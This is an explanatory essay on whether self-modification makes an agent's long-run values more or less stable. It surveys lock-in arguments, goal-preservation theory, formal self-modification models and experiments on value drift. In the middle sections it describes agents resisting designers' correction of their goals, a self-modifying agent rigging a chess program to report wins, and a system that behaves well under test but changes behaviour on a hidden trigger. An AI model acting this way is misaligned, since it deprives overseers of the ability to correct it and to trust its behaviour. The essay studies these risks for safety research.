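# Does self-modification make long-run values more stable or less? Lock-in, value change and selection

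## The dispute and the terms it uses

Self-modification is an agent's deliberate change of its own beliefs, values or workings. People already do a little of it when they choose new friends or take up meditation, and an AI system could do much more by editing its own code or retraining itself. A closely related power is the creation of designed beings, which are people or AI systems whose values are at least partly chosen by their makers. Writers on the long-term future disagree about how these two powers would affect values over centuries or millions of years. Some expect them to let values persist more or less for ever, while others expect them to make values change faster.

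In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), published by Forethought, which researches the arrival of advanced AI, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that values could persist. He is answering the objection that, extinction aside, the effects of anything people do now will eventually disappear. He grants that values have always changed, but argues that technology could remove the reasons: people die, they cannot settle what the next generation will value, and they cannot build institutions that reliably represent their goals after them. He describes four technologies that would give people more control: institutions run by artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any task a human can), immortality, the design of new beings, and strong self-modification. He adds that disruption would be reduced by technological maturity (the point at which nobody has a useful technology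 left to discover), a global concentration of power, and a lasting military advantage for defenders.

He argues that values have changed partly because children do not inherit their parents' values intact. Most future beings will probably be AI systems, and their makers will choose the systems' preferences. With enough technology, parents could do the same for biological offspring. A dictator could then rule without surveillance because citizens would be designed to approve of him. Even without a dictator, a society could entrench the morals of its day by designing children who share them, if moral progress depends on new generations forming their own views.

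Strong self-modification is the power to choose one's own beliefs and preferences precisely. MacAskill's example is a religious zealot who gives himself unshakeable certainty that his religion is true, so that no new evidence could ever rationally change his mind. A political extremist might give himself an irrevocable preference for his party. Social pressure might lead ordinary people to make their abhorrence of some condemned view permanent. Even a modest change can be hard to undo if it includes a desire to keep it, as when someone chooses both to obey a teacher and to want to go on obeying him. MacAskill says self-modification matters for the long term if the people who modify themselves will also hold power for an extremely long time.

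MacAskill posted a summary of the essay on LessWrong, an internet forum, where one reader drew the opposite conclusion. This reader saw self-modification and the design of beings as sources of instability, a kind of faster evolution. Some actors would find ways to lock themselves in permanently, the reader argued, but they would then lose to actors who could still change. Another commenter doubted that people would want to stay the same at all. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a different reader of the same summary, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, assumed that the pace of change in values and institutions will slow greatly.

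The faster-evolution comment is only a few sentences long and leaves its premises unstated, but others have developed similar arguments more fully. In a 2022 book review, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson objected to an earlier version of MacAskill's view. He pointed out that firms, clubs, cities and nations are roughly immortal, yet their values often change greatly. This is good evidence that a long life is not enough to keep values stable. It is weaker evidence about agents whose values are designed, since no firm has ever been able to choose the values of its recruits. The fear behind the comment is of what Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen.

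### What the reply has to assume

Selection operates only while competition continues. An actor that has defeated or bound all its rivals cannot lose to them, which is why MacAskill's list includes concentrated power and defensive advantage.

The argument also requires that fixing values lowers fitness, meaning the rate at which a group gains members or resources relative to others. The comment treats this as obvious. An army is clearly at a disadvantage if it can't change its tactics, but much less clearly so if it can't change what it is fighting for.

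The changeable actors' advantage also has to arrive before actors with fixed values have made themselves secure, and MacAskill thinks such actors can become secure in stages. A government that can count on ten years in power may use them to secure another twenty, and those twenty to secure forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If he is right, an actor with fixed values can survive without being the fittest in the long run, as long as it secures each new period in power before the last one ends.

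Finally, "losing" has to mean losing what the locked actors care about. Suppose a religious community shrinks from half of humanity to a thousandth of it. If its members wanted only to live by their faith on their own land, and they still live that way, they have lost nothing that mattered to them. A movement that wanted most of the galaxy's resources put to one use would have failed almost completely after the same decline. Sometimes a group loses almost regardless of its aims. Assadi recounts that when farmers began to displace hunter-gatherers, the foragers had to migrate, die or take up farming themselves, though early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers.

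### Lock-in

The literature uses "lock-in" in several senses, and the choice of sense can settle part of the dispute in advance. MacAskill takes the best definition he knows from Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*. On their account a feature of the world is locked in at a given time if two conditions hold:

- Before that time, there is notable uncertainty about how the feature will turn out in the long run.
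- After that time, the uncertainty is significantly smaller, and far fewer possibilities keep a non-trivial probability.

The probabilities are meant to be those of a very well-informed observer who had watched millions of civilisations like ours. Global value lock-in is the special case in which the locked-in feature is the values of powerful actors. Before lock-in, powerful actors might end up with many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it.

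Lock-in in this sense can happen even if the world keeps changing and people have the power to change it. Finnveden and colleagues contrast their definition with one from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, on which key aspects of a civilisation's future become almost impossible to change. In a world of designed beings, it is hard to say for whom change would be impossible. Citizens built to love their government may have every vote and weapon they need to remove it, but they never will because they will never want to.

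MacAskill has the same trouble with the word "lock-in". It suggests a state that nobody can escape, but in some of his central scenarios rulers could change their minds and don't. Defining it as a state that persists with high probability would exclude a society caught for ever in a cycle of boom and bust, which is locked into something even though no phase of the cycle lasts. And since nobody can say exactly how much uncertainty is "notable", there is no sharp line between lock-in and a large amount of predictable path-dependence. He therefore prefers the term "persistent path-dependence", meaning effects that could easily not have occurred, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably change the expected value of the future.

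Whether the LessWrong objection applies can depend on how lock-in is defined. The forum post *what is lock in* reports an older definition by Riedel, under which values are locked in when an AGI "singleton", a single decision-maker at the top of the world order, holds values that do not change. Such a singleton has no rivals on Earth to lose to, so the objection would not apply.

The objection does not predict that values will keep changing forever. Hanson distinguishes two ways they might stop. One power with stable values might take over the world, or, in a stable universe, competition among many evolving parties might make some "fittest" values the most common. Assadi similarly allows that once technology stagnates, one set of practices may stay dominant indefinitely. So the critics can accept that values will eventually be stable, but they deny that these will be values somebody chose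 to preserve. If that outcome were certain from the start, it would not count as lock-in under the two-part definition, since there would have been no uncertainty to reduce.

### An agent, a lineage, a society

Much of the disagreement is about whether to look for stability in a single agent, a lineage or a society. A single agent has stable values if it wants the same things at the end of its life as at the beginning. A lineage is an agent together with all its later versions, copies and designed successors, and it has stable values if each member passes them on. Fidelity is the probability that a successor keeps its predecessor's values, or the degree to which it does. Value drift is any change in those values that the earlier self did not intend. A society's values also depend on how many members and how much power each lineage has.

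Stability at one of these levels does not guarantee it at another. People's values change in predictable ways as they age, yet a society with a constant mix of ages can keep a constant mix of values. The reverse case, in which a society's values change while each person's stay the same, matters more here. Suppose two lineages both copy their values perfectly. One starts with 99% of the population and grows by 1% a year, while the other starts with 1% and grows by 3%. After about 234 years, the second lineage and its values are in the majority.

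MacAskill's two mechanisms act on agents and lineages, while the LessWrong reply concerns the society. Both can be right if every lineage that locks in its values keeps them but most of those lineages dwindle.

### Final values and methods

A final value is something an agent wants for its own sake. A method is any plan, skill, belief or technology that the agent uses to pursue a final value and can replace without changing that value. For example, parents who want their child to be well change their method, but not their final value, when they switch from a family remedy to antibiotics.

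The zealot fixes a belief, and if evidence can't change it, he may make mistakes that his rivals avoid. The extremist, who fixes a preference for his party, can still learn everything about winning elections. If he wants the party to win for its own sake, he has fixed a final value but can still change all his methods. A lineage is locked if its members can no longer change some feature of themselves, and changeable if they still can. A lineage that has locked only its final values is therefore in a quite different position from one that has locked its whole design.

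It is uncertain how cleanly a real mind's goals can be separated from what it learns. Finnveden and colleagues note that an AGI would have to keep learning facts and revising its rules of thumb. Perhaps its goals could remain unaffected by this. In humans, however, values seem to be spread through many heuristics, intuitions and patterns of thought, and new experience can shift them.

### What "faster evolution" means

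According to W. W. Norton's textbook chapter *The Components of Natural Selection*, natural selection is inevitable wherever there is variation, inheritance and differential reproductive success. A town's bakeries illustrate this. Their recipes differ (variation), and a baker who opens a second shop takes her recipe with her (inheritance). Shops with long queues open branches while others close (differential reproductive success), so the town's bread changes as some lineages of shops grow faster than others. Similarly, in the wolf example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, genes for long legs spread because long-legged wolves catch prey that shorter-legged wolves would just miss.

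The recipe example also applies to values, and this creates a problem for MacAskill's side. The perfect transmission he describes is perfect inheritance, which protects a lineage's values from drift but also preserves the differences between lineages that selection acts on. High fidelity alone therefore cannot stop selection among values. Selection stops only if lineages no longer differ in their values or if those values no longer affect growth.

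Deliberate redesign changes the kind of variation that selection acts on. Genetic mutations are small, random and roughly reversible, whereas an AI system might design a successor that has little in common with it. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models this as a one-way walk through a tree of possible programs, in which humans decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive. Without further assumptions, fitness need not rise in this model. For example, if every program designs exactly one successor, selection has no alternatives to act on, and fitness can follow any path, including one that falls towards zero.

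Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, make the "faster" part precise. Individuals in their model choose between two actions, only one of which succeeds in a given generation, and those who choose wrongly leave no offspring. If the first action succeeds with probability *p*, a lineage grows fastest when a fraction *p* of its members choose it. Any other fraction *f* costs it, in expected logarithmic growth per generation,

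*p* log(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)).

Suppose the best fraction is 70% and a lineage is stuck at 50%. The loss is about 0.08 per generation. After a hundred generations, the lineage would typically be about 3,700 times smaller than a rival that started at the same size and used the best fraction.

Lo and Zhao compare three ways of closing such a gap. Under Darwinian evolution, each lineage's behaviour is fixed, so the population adapts only as lineages that already behave well outgrow the rest. This can take arbitrarily long if those lineages start out rare. Under Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn and pass on what they have learned. Agent-directed evolution adds a search in which each individual decides how many variants of itself to generate, tests them, and keeps the best for further learning. When learning is effective enough, agent-directed evolution adapts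 fastest and Darwinian evolution slowest.

This supports the LessWrong comment on speed, but in the model it is behaviour that adapts. The individuals have no final values to fix or leave open. The closest equivalent is the standard an agent uses to test its variants, and Lo and Zhao also work out what happens when that standard is wrong. More search then brings the agent more quickly to the behaviour the standard favours, and the loss of growth never disappears. Selection can eventually correct the population, though perhaps slowly. If the standard is read as the agent's final values, which goes beyond the paper, the result is mixed for the critics. Agents that rewrite themselves would keep getting better at pursuing whatever they already value, while the pressure on those values would still come from ordinary selection, at its own pace.

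## How an agent that rewrites itself can keep its values, and how it can fail

An agent that rewrites itself gets better at pursuing its values only if those values survive the rewriting. The best-known argument that they usually will is in *The basic AI drives* (2008), by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Suppose an AI system wants as many paperclips as possible and could edit itself to want stamps instead. It predicts what each choice would lead to and judges the results by what it wants now. If it makes the edit, its future self will make stamps, and there will be fewer paperclips. So it refuses, even though its future self would be satisfied with the stamps.

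The same reasoning applies to almost any goal that a future self could help achieve, so Omohundro expects almost all advanced systems to protect their goals. He calls this a drive, meaning a tendency that will appear in sufficiently advanced systems of any design unless someone explicitly counteracts it. He also expects goal-seeking systems to study and improve their own workings, so the agent he describes keeps its final values while freely rewriting its methods.

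Omohundro allows for exceptional systems that will want to change their goals. Suppose the paperclip maker loses ten paperclips whenever it gives in to a blackmailer, but would lose a hundred if it refused and he carried out his threat. It gives in, so blackmailers keep coming. If it could make itself hate giving in, and show them the change, they would have no reason to threaten it. The edit would serve its present goal, but the new preference would remain after the threats stopped. Other agents have goals about their own goals. A smoker may want to stop wanting cigarettes, and someone who values an open mind may object to making any value permanent.

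### Three ways of judging a rewrite

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, put the argument into mathematics and found that it depends on how the agent evaluates the future. Time in their model passes in steps. At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment returns a percept, which is whatever the agent then observes. The agent has a belief, which gives the probability of each percept after any history of actions and percepts, and a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action given the history. A utility function scores each step between 0 and 1. Later steps count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so the agent tries to maximise the expected value of

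score at step 1 + γ × score at step 2 + γ² × score at step 3 + …

The total can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9.

Each of the agent's actions has two parts: something it does in the world, and a choice of the policy or utility function it will have at the next step. The agent modifies itself by choosing a policy or utility function different from its current one. Everitt and colleagues let the agent make any modification at any time. This overstates what a real system could do, but a guarantee that holds for such an agent also holds for less capable ones. They measure the agent's performance by its original utility function, no matter how often it has replaced that function.

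To judge an action, the agent needs a utility function to score the future with and an assumption about which policy will be choosing its later actions. Write *h*′ for the history after the current step, *u*ₜ for the present utility function, *u*ₜ₊₁ for the next one, π for the policy under evaluation and πₜ₊₁ for the policy that the action installs. E stands for the expected value, and *V* for the value of everything that follows, worked out in the same way. Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent:

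- A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then: E[*u*ₜ₊₁(*h*′) + γ*V*(π, *h*′)].
- An ignorant agent scores the future with its present utility function, but assumes that its present policy will go on choosing its actions whatever it does to itself: E[*u*ₜ(*h*′) + γ*V*(π, *h*′)].
- A realistic agent scores the future with its present utility function and takes into account that the policy it installs will do the choosing: E[*u*ₜ(*h*′) + γ*V*(πₜ₊₁, *h*′)].

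Their example is a chess-playing agent that discovers a bug in its text interface. By typing a certain command instead of a move, it can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose each step is a whole game, scored 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and γ is 0.9. The agent will win 60% of its games if it keeps its utility function, but 10% if it switches to the constant one, because every move will then seem equally good. The agents value the games after the choice as follows.

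| Agent | Value of keeping the utility function | Value of switching | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 1 × 10 = 10 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | Keeps |

Changing the numbers wouldn't stop the hedonistic agent from switching, since no utility function can beat one that guarantees the maximum score. After the switch, it may care only about surviving to keep collecting that score, and Everitt and colleagues warn that such an agent could be hard to stop. The ignorant agent may damage itself by accident, because it can't tell a harmless edit from one that wrecks its circuits.

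A realistic agent makes only safe modifications if its first policy is optimal, meaning that no other policy would do better by its utility function. The proof considers one modification at a time. Suppose the current policy is optimal by the original utility function, and the agent is considering a successor that would act worse after some percept. Because the agent gives every percept at least a small probability, installing this successor would lower its expected score below what it could get by keeping its current policy. An optimal policy would therefore not install it. Any successor it does install must also be optimal, so the same reasoning applies to that successor's choice.

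Everitt and colleagues call it nearly tautological that realistic agents perform well, since their value function measures performance. They also prove that no optimal policy can go wrong, even if the agent breaks ties at random. This guarantee covers the agent's behavior, so a realistic agent may still replace its code with a faster version that behaves the same way. It may even become an agent that would behave badly after actions it will never take, which is harmless unless someone else can put it in the situation those actions would lead to.

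The theorem doesn't cover the blackmailed paperclip maker or the reluctant smoker, because Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent's utility doesn't depend on its self-modifications and that the environment doesn't respond to them. An agent that keeps its utility function also won't necessarily do what its designers intended. The chess agent's utility is whatever reward the interface reports, so a realistic version would keep that goal but might still rig the chess program to report wins.

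Realistic agents also resist correction. If the designers specified the wrong goal, the agent will try to stop them from changing it. If they intended its utility function to change as it learned what people value, it has a reason to modify itself so that it stops learning this. The drive that Omohundro describes can therefore lock in values before anyone is satisfied with them.

### Copies, votes and stored originals

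An agent that wants to keep its values can still fail to do so. Suppose each successor has a 99.9% chance of keeping its predecessor's values, and nobody checks or repairs the result. The chance that the values are intact is about 37% after 1,000 steps (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) and about one in 22,000 after 10,000 steps. At four generations a century, humans would take 25,000 years to go through 1,000 steps. An AI system that rewrote itself every day would take less than three years. So if each step were equally reliable in both cases, frequent self-modification would make values far less stable, as the LessWrong critic expects.

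Fidelity need not be the same, though. Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution run by AGI systems could almost eliminate such losses, because digital systems can check and repair what they store. The simplest method is to keep several copies and go by the majority. Suppose there are three copies, each wrong 1% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority errs only if at least two of them are wrong:

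3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or about 0.03%.

If the lineage in the last paragraph kept three independent copies of its values, each 99.9% reliable at each step, and corrected any copy that differed from the other two at every step, its chance of keeping its values intact through 1,000 steps would rise from 37% to about 99.7%. With five copies, its chance of failing over the same 1,000 steps would be about 0.001%.

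With the right error-correcting code, engineers can do better than plain copying and make the chance of losing a long message as small as they like, using only a small constant multiple of the storage. Computation also needs protection. A machine can do each part of the work several times on different hardware and pass on the most common answer. For a computation of *w* operations, this raises the total to something proportional to *w* log *w*, which remains practical even when *w* is enormous. These methods assume that errors are independent, but a meteor that hits a computer destroys every copy inside it. So the institution would also keep its copies far apart, first around the Earth and later in space. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all.

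Finnveden and colleagues propose storing whole minds as well as written statements of values. The Bible has influenced people for thousands of years, but nobody can ask its writers about a technology they never imagined. If it becomes possible to run a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer, an institution could consult copies of its founders. Failing that, it could preserve an AGI that had discussed hard cases with them at length. Whenever a new dilemma arose, the institution would start up the stored mind, explain the situation, and ask for a judgment. The mind's values would not have drifted in storage, because it had not been running.

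### An intact file and a changed mind

A machine can tell whether a file has changed by comparing it with a copy, but that comparison can't show whether a mind that has since learned a great deal still uses the file as intended. As Finnveden and colleagues point out, error correction guarantees that a computer stores its data and runs its programs correctly. It doesn't protect against changes that come from running them correctly on new information. Suppose an institution's charter requires it to protect every citizen, and people later learn to copy themselves. If the officials decide that copies aren't citizens, they may have betrayed the charter without changing its text. The same thing could happen with any goal whose terms take on a new meaning as the agent learns more about the world.

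Even an exact copy of a mind doesn't always share the original's goal. If a person wants his own happiness, each copy of him will want its own happiness instead of his. Finnveden and colleagues mention this as a drawback of using copies of human brains, because the copies could come into conflict with one another. If "the same values" means values described in the same words, such a lineage preserves them perfectly, but its members pursue different outcomes.

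The stored original has a related weakness, because it knows nothing about what has happened since its creation. Somebody has to brief it, and its answer may depend on the briefing. Finnveden and colleagues propose starting up many copies, giving them the evidence and arguments in different orders, and letting them discuss the case and comment on one another's briefings. If the answers varied with something that the copies agreed was irrelevant, this would be a sign of drift or ambiguity. A less-informed version could also question a better-informed one and object if it had broken a rule that the original never wanted broken. But many good decisions sound terrible in summary, so the less-informed version would need to be very sure before overruling the better-informed one.

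Voting removes random errors, but it doesn't help against an argument that misleads every copy in the same way. If copies err 1% of the time and half of those errors come from arguments that sway them all, the majority will be wrong at least 0.5% of the time however many copies vote. An institution determined to avoid drift could refuse to look at such arguments. Finnveden and colleagues think such an institution could even halt philosophical progress for this purpose, or all technological and social change, though they hope few would want to.

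Finnveden and colleagues conclude that an institution could, more likely than not, eliminate practically any internal drift it wanted to. They assume that people have already learned to build AGI systems that share their goals, and that the institution already dominates the world and so can use slow and wasteful methods. An actor with serious rivals would have to consider the time and resources this checking takes. Some of the methods might also be morally wrong, because repeatedly resetting a mind may harm it, if it can be harmed at all.

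### Agents that choose slightly wrongly

Everitt and colleagues' theorem applies only to an agent that always chooses the best option. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, ask what happens if the agent falls slightly short. Using the same model, they define an ε-optimiser as an agent whose expected discounted total is at most ε below the best it could achieve. An agent like this can go badly wrong by modifying itself. At step *t*, its expected loss from then on, by its original utility function, can be as large as

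ε/γᵗ⁻¹, up to the maximum of 1/(1 − γ).

The permitted loss grows exponentially with time because an ε-optimiser's shortfall is measured from its starting point and, with γ less than 1, the distant future hardly counts from there. Suppose γ is 0.99, so that the maximum score is 100, and ε is 0.1. A modification that will make the agent lose 50 at step 700 lowers its total, measured from the start, by only about 0.04. This is less than ε, so the agent may make the modification. By about step 690 the permitted loss has reached 100, and the agent may have become useless for its original purpose.

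An agent that couldn't modify itself would keep the same policy, with the same small shortfall, in every later situation. A self-modifying agent can install a successor that isn't an ε-optimiser, as long as the damage comes late enough. Heavier discounting lets the damage start sooner. With γ at 0.9 and the same tolerance relative to the maximum, the permitted loss covers everything the agent could gain after about 67 steps.

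Bounded knowledge doesn't have this effect. Tětek and colleagues consider agents that always choose what they judge to be the best option but have a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs about the world, or a discount factor that is too low. If the utility function is wrong by up to 0.001 at each step and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the agent can lose at most 0.2 out of 100. With an equally small error in its beliefs, it can lose up to about 18. That is a serious loss, but the limit is the same at step 10,000 as at step 1, because the agent would never install a successor that acts worse by its own slightly mistaken standard.

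Care in choosing successors therefore matters more for the long-run stability of an agent's values than being right about the world. An agent that optimises perfectly will preserve its goal even if that goal is distorted, but a slightly careless agent may gradually lose a goal that was exactly right.

Tětek and colleagues describe a worst case and show that some agents would come close to it, but they don't claim that a typical ε-optimiser would. Their result removes a guarantee without showing that decay is likely. It also depends on discounting. If an agent really cares 1% less about each step than the one before, it has lost almost nothing by its own standard. The decay is a problem when the agent's designers care about the distant future and included a discount factor only to make the calculations manageable.

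Their model includes nobody who could correct the agent, but one of their inequalities suggests a way to correct it. In any situation where the original policy is within ε of optimal, restoring it does at most ε worse than keeping the latest policy, and may recover everything the agent has lost since. This is the same idea as Finnveden and colleagues' stored original, with the same limitation that the original must still be nearly optimal in a world that may have changed.

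### Trusting a successor

A realistic agent has to predict what its successor will do. This is difficult when the successor is more capable, because it is built to find actions the present agent wouldn't think of. The agent therefore needs some general reason to trust whatever the successor decides. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in a 2013 paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. They call an agent "tiling" if it would approve building successors much like itself, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

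Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove, in some logical system T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same T. The agent knows that the successor will prove in T that each action is safe before taking it. To approve the successor, the agent must infer from this that the actions are safe, which requires proving within T that T's proofs can be trusted.

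A theorem by the logician Martin Löb rules this out. For any system T strong enough to handle ordinary arithmetic, if T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true", then T can already prove P. So if T could prove this for every P, it could prove every statement, including that 0 equals 1, and would be inconsistent. The agent could still check each of the successor's actions in advance, but then it would have to think of them all itself.

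One way out is to build a successor that uses a weaker system, which T can prove trustworthy. That successor must then give its own successor a still weaker system, and so on. Each generation can prove less than the last, and a lineage that starts with a stack of ten such systems can rewrite itself only a fixed number of times. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle, but they regarded the problem as only partly solved.

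If a lineage of AI systems makes few changes to itself, perhaps it doesn't need proof that each one preserves its values. It could rely on tests and experience, as human engineers do. But if it makes a billion changes and wants a 90% chance that none of them corrupts its values, it can accept a risk of only about one in ten billion per change. Ordinary testing doesn't give that much confidence, so the lineage would have to modify itself less often, find a way to undo its mistakes, or prove what it can.

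Later work replaces proof with expected utility. *Understanding Trust* sketches tiling results for agents that choose whatever has the highest expected utility. Its motive is safety, since an AI system's initial safeguards aren't enough if it will later want to remove them by editing itself or manipulating people. *Tiling Without Omniscience* drops the assumption that an agent knows exactly what its future self will judge best. If the agent's estimate can be off by ε, modifying itself can look better than staying as it is by at most ε, and this apparent advantage disappears only if learning brings ε down towards zero. The limit applies to a single choice, not to the total over the many choices a lineage of agents makes.

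The Gödel machine, a theoretical design that Everitt and colleagues take as an example, rewrites its own code only when it has proved that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. Recent coding agents that edit their own code are much less strict. Wang, Piękos and colleagues report in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that these agents generally favour versions that do well on programming tests, and they found a mismatch between an agent's test score and its potential for further self-improvement. If an agent's score is a poor guide even to how capable its descendants will be, it is unlikely to be a good guide to what they will value.

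### Values that have no place of their own

Everitt and colleagues treat the utility function as a separate object, which the agent can keep by choosing it again. But if an AGI's values are spread throughout its mind, as human values seem to be, it may be impossible to edit a skill without changing a value. For example, a surgeon who trains herself not to be upset by blood, intending only to operate better, may find after some years that she cares less about her patients' pain.

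Everitt and colleagues assume in their theorem that the agent knows what each modification will do to it, and they name relaxing this assumption as an important next step. The surgeon wants to stay compassionate, but she doesn't fully know what her training will do to her. A realistic agent is in the same position, so it can't rely on the theorem, even if it judges the future by its present values.

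If the agent can't foresee the effects of an edit, it can look for them afterwards. Finnveden and colleagues suggest testing an AI system in many simulated situations, above all in emergencies where it could do great harm. But a system with the wrong values could behave well in every test and change its behaviour only when someone presented the factors of a particular very large number. Such factors are easy to check but can be practically impossible to find, so the testers may be unable to include them in a test.

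Finnveden and colleagues would cover this gap by supervising a system whenever it met a kind of input that nobody could have tested, and by examining its internal computations for signs of changed goals. They think an institution willing to bear the cost could probably develop AGI that is transparent enough for this eventually. If such AGI is possible, scattered values would make self-modification slower and more expensive, but values could still stay stable. Otherwise, every large improvement in an agent's abilities would put its values at some risk.

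### Holding goals still or limiting their pace

In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel distinguishes two aims a designer might have. Under goal stability, a system keeps its top-level goals while the rest of it changes. Under moderated goal evolution, those goals may change too, but only at a modest pace. In both cases, he would give the system a metagoal, a goal about how its goals should change, and have it spend part of its effort pursuing it.

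The metagoal for stability is to make each change of goals smaller than the last. If *d* measures the distance between two sets of goals, and G(*t*) is the system's goals at time *t*, the system tries to ensure that after each interval N

*d*(G(*t* + N), G(*t*)) < *c* × *d*(G(*t*), G(*t* − N)), with *c* less than 1.

If *c* is 0.9 and the first change has size 1, the next must be smaller than 0.9, the one after that smaller than 0.81, and the total can't exceed 10. One version of moderated evolution requires only that the goals move no more than some limit *k* in each interval. If *k* is 1, the goals could be 1,000 units from their starting point after 1,000 intervals. Limiting the pace doesn't limit the total distance, though it does give people time to notice where a system is heading.

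Goertzel expects random influences to keep disturbing the goals, so the stability metagoal would only reduce the changes to a small, steady tremor. He compares the system to a damped oscillator that keeps receiving random kicks. But an oscillator has a spring that pulls it back to the same place. The metagoal slows change without pulling the goals back, because it has the system compare its goals only with its recent ones. If the tremor consisted of independent changes of size 0.01, the goals would typically have moved about 0.3 from where they began after 1,000 intervals, and about 1 after 10,000. To pull them back, the system would have to compare them with its original goals.

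He also argues that the system would settle into the same fixed probability distribution over its possible states wherever it started. If that were true, two systems that started with opposite goals would eventually have the same chance of holding any given goal. Their goals might be stable, but they would not depend on the values their makers gave them. Goertzel offers the argument only as a sketch and lists several ways it could fail. The system might put too little effort into the metagoal, rare shocks might undo years of stability, or the distance measure might miss the changes that matter most.

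Goertzel doubts that designers could keep a system's goals fixed by freezing the part that holds them. He argues that the parts that can still change would often bypass the frozen part, and that the system might persuade or bribe outsiders to alter it. He also doesn't trust a group of AI systems to watch over one another unless the watchers are well motivated themselves. Finnveden and colleagues rely on this condition, because their watchers start with the original values and can be reset to them. So they and Goertzel disagree largely about whether anyone can build the first watchers correctly.

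An agent of the kind Omohundro describes wouldn't choose moderated evolution, because even a slow change from valuing paperclips to valuing stamps would mean fewer paperclips. The agent would have to value the metagoal from the start, as someone might who hopes to become wiser but doesn't yet know what a wiser person would want. Goertzel suggests that a system could let its goals evolve when this seems safe and keep them fixed when too much is uncertain. Its final values could still change, and its earlier self would have approved the pace of change without knowing what those values would become.

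## Experiments on how AI systems keep or lose their values

Researchers can give a language model a value, retrain the model on its own answers, and measure what happens to the value. In a small experiment from 2026, the experimenter used fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrow set of examples, to make two open models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, prefer risky gambles. In each round, the model wrote six answers to every prompt. A judge, such as the same model before fine-tuning, compared each answer with an alternative and kept the two it preferred. The experimenter then trained the model on those answers and checked on fresh prompts how often it chose the risky gamble. In other runs, the experimenter tracked a tendency to write insecure code.

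Two measurements from the first round provide most of the information needed to predict where the value ends up. One is the spread of the candidate answers, which is the standard deviation of the value across them. The other is agreement, the correlation between the judge's preferences and the value. The experimenter multiplied the two to estimate how far the kept answers would lie from the average, following the Price equation, which describes how selection changes a population. Suppose a model chooses risk in half of its answers, the spread is 0.4 and the agreement is 0.5. The model should then have chosen risk in about 70% of the kept answers (0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5), and should choose it at about the same rate after training on them.

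Forecasts of a run's final value from first-round measurements were off by 0.12 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.43 for a forecast of no change. Most of the change came in the first few rounds. In one run, the answers had become so alike that the judge had little to choose between, and the value was stuck until the experimenter mixed in answers from the original model. In another, the preference for risk had risen almost to the top of the scale, and a new judge that always favoured the least risky answer brought it down.

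Omohundro's agents would protect their values, but the model in this loop had no way to do so, and the judge's choices determined how its value changed. The models were small and the runs were short, with forecasts tested up to four rounds ahead. Agreement could also shift during a run, and in some sets of runs that differed only in their random seed, the value rose in some runs and fell in others.

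### Instructions, training and choice

The preference for gambling changed because training changed the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. We can call this training drift, a change in a model's dispositions that training causes and the model didn't choose. In instruction drift, an agent gradually stops following something in its prompt while its weights stay the same. In a chosen change, the agent decides what it or its successor will value.

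Studies often use "drift" for instruction drift, training drift and chosen change alike, but the three matter very differently over long periods. Instruction drift normally ends with the session, because restarting the agent restores the same weights and prompt. Training drift lasts, because every later copy inherits the altered weights. MacAskill and his critics disagree about chosen change. Evidence about long-run values must therefore come mainly from training drift and chosen change.

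Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, measured instruction drift in agents built on GPT-5 mini, Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1. Each agent wrote twelve pieces of code for one project. Its system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before anything else, told it to favour one value over another:

- Utility or privacy: whether to pass on users' records raw or anonymised.
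- Convenience or security: whether to write passwords directly into the code.
- Efficiency or security: whether to rely on a stored login or check it again before a sensitive operation.

In half of the experiments, the code contained comments opposing the instruction. The mildest were friendly tips from a fellow developer, for example that the login check takes about 150 milliseconds. The harshest were warnings that outside auditors had found a critical privacy breach and that major fines might follow. Saebo and colleagues tested each pair in both directions, with and without comments, in ten runs each.

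GPT-5 mini passed on raw records as instructed when there were no comments, but disobeyed almost every time when comments urged privacy. Haiku 4.5 also moved strongly towards privacy. Both increasingly refused to write passwords into the code when comments warned against it. When the instruction favoured efficiency and the comments favoured security, GPT-5 mini was disobeying in every run by the ninth task, while Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely disobeyed. Pressure away from privacy and security had little effect on GPT-5 mini or Haiku 4.5, but Grok Code Fast 1's clearest deliberate violations came when it was told to protect privacy and the comments argued for more useful data.

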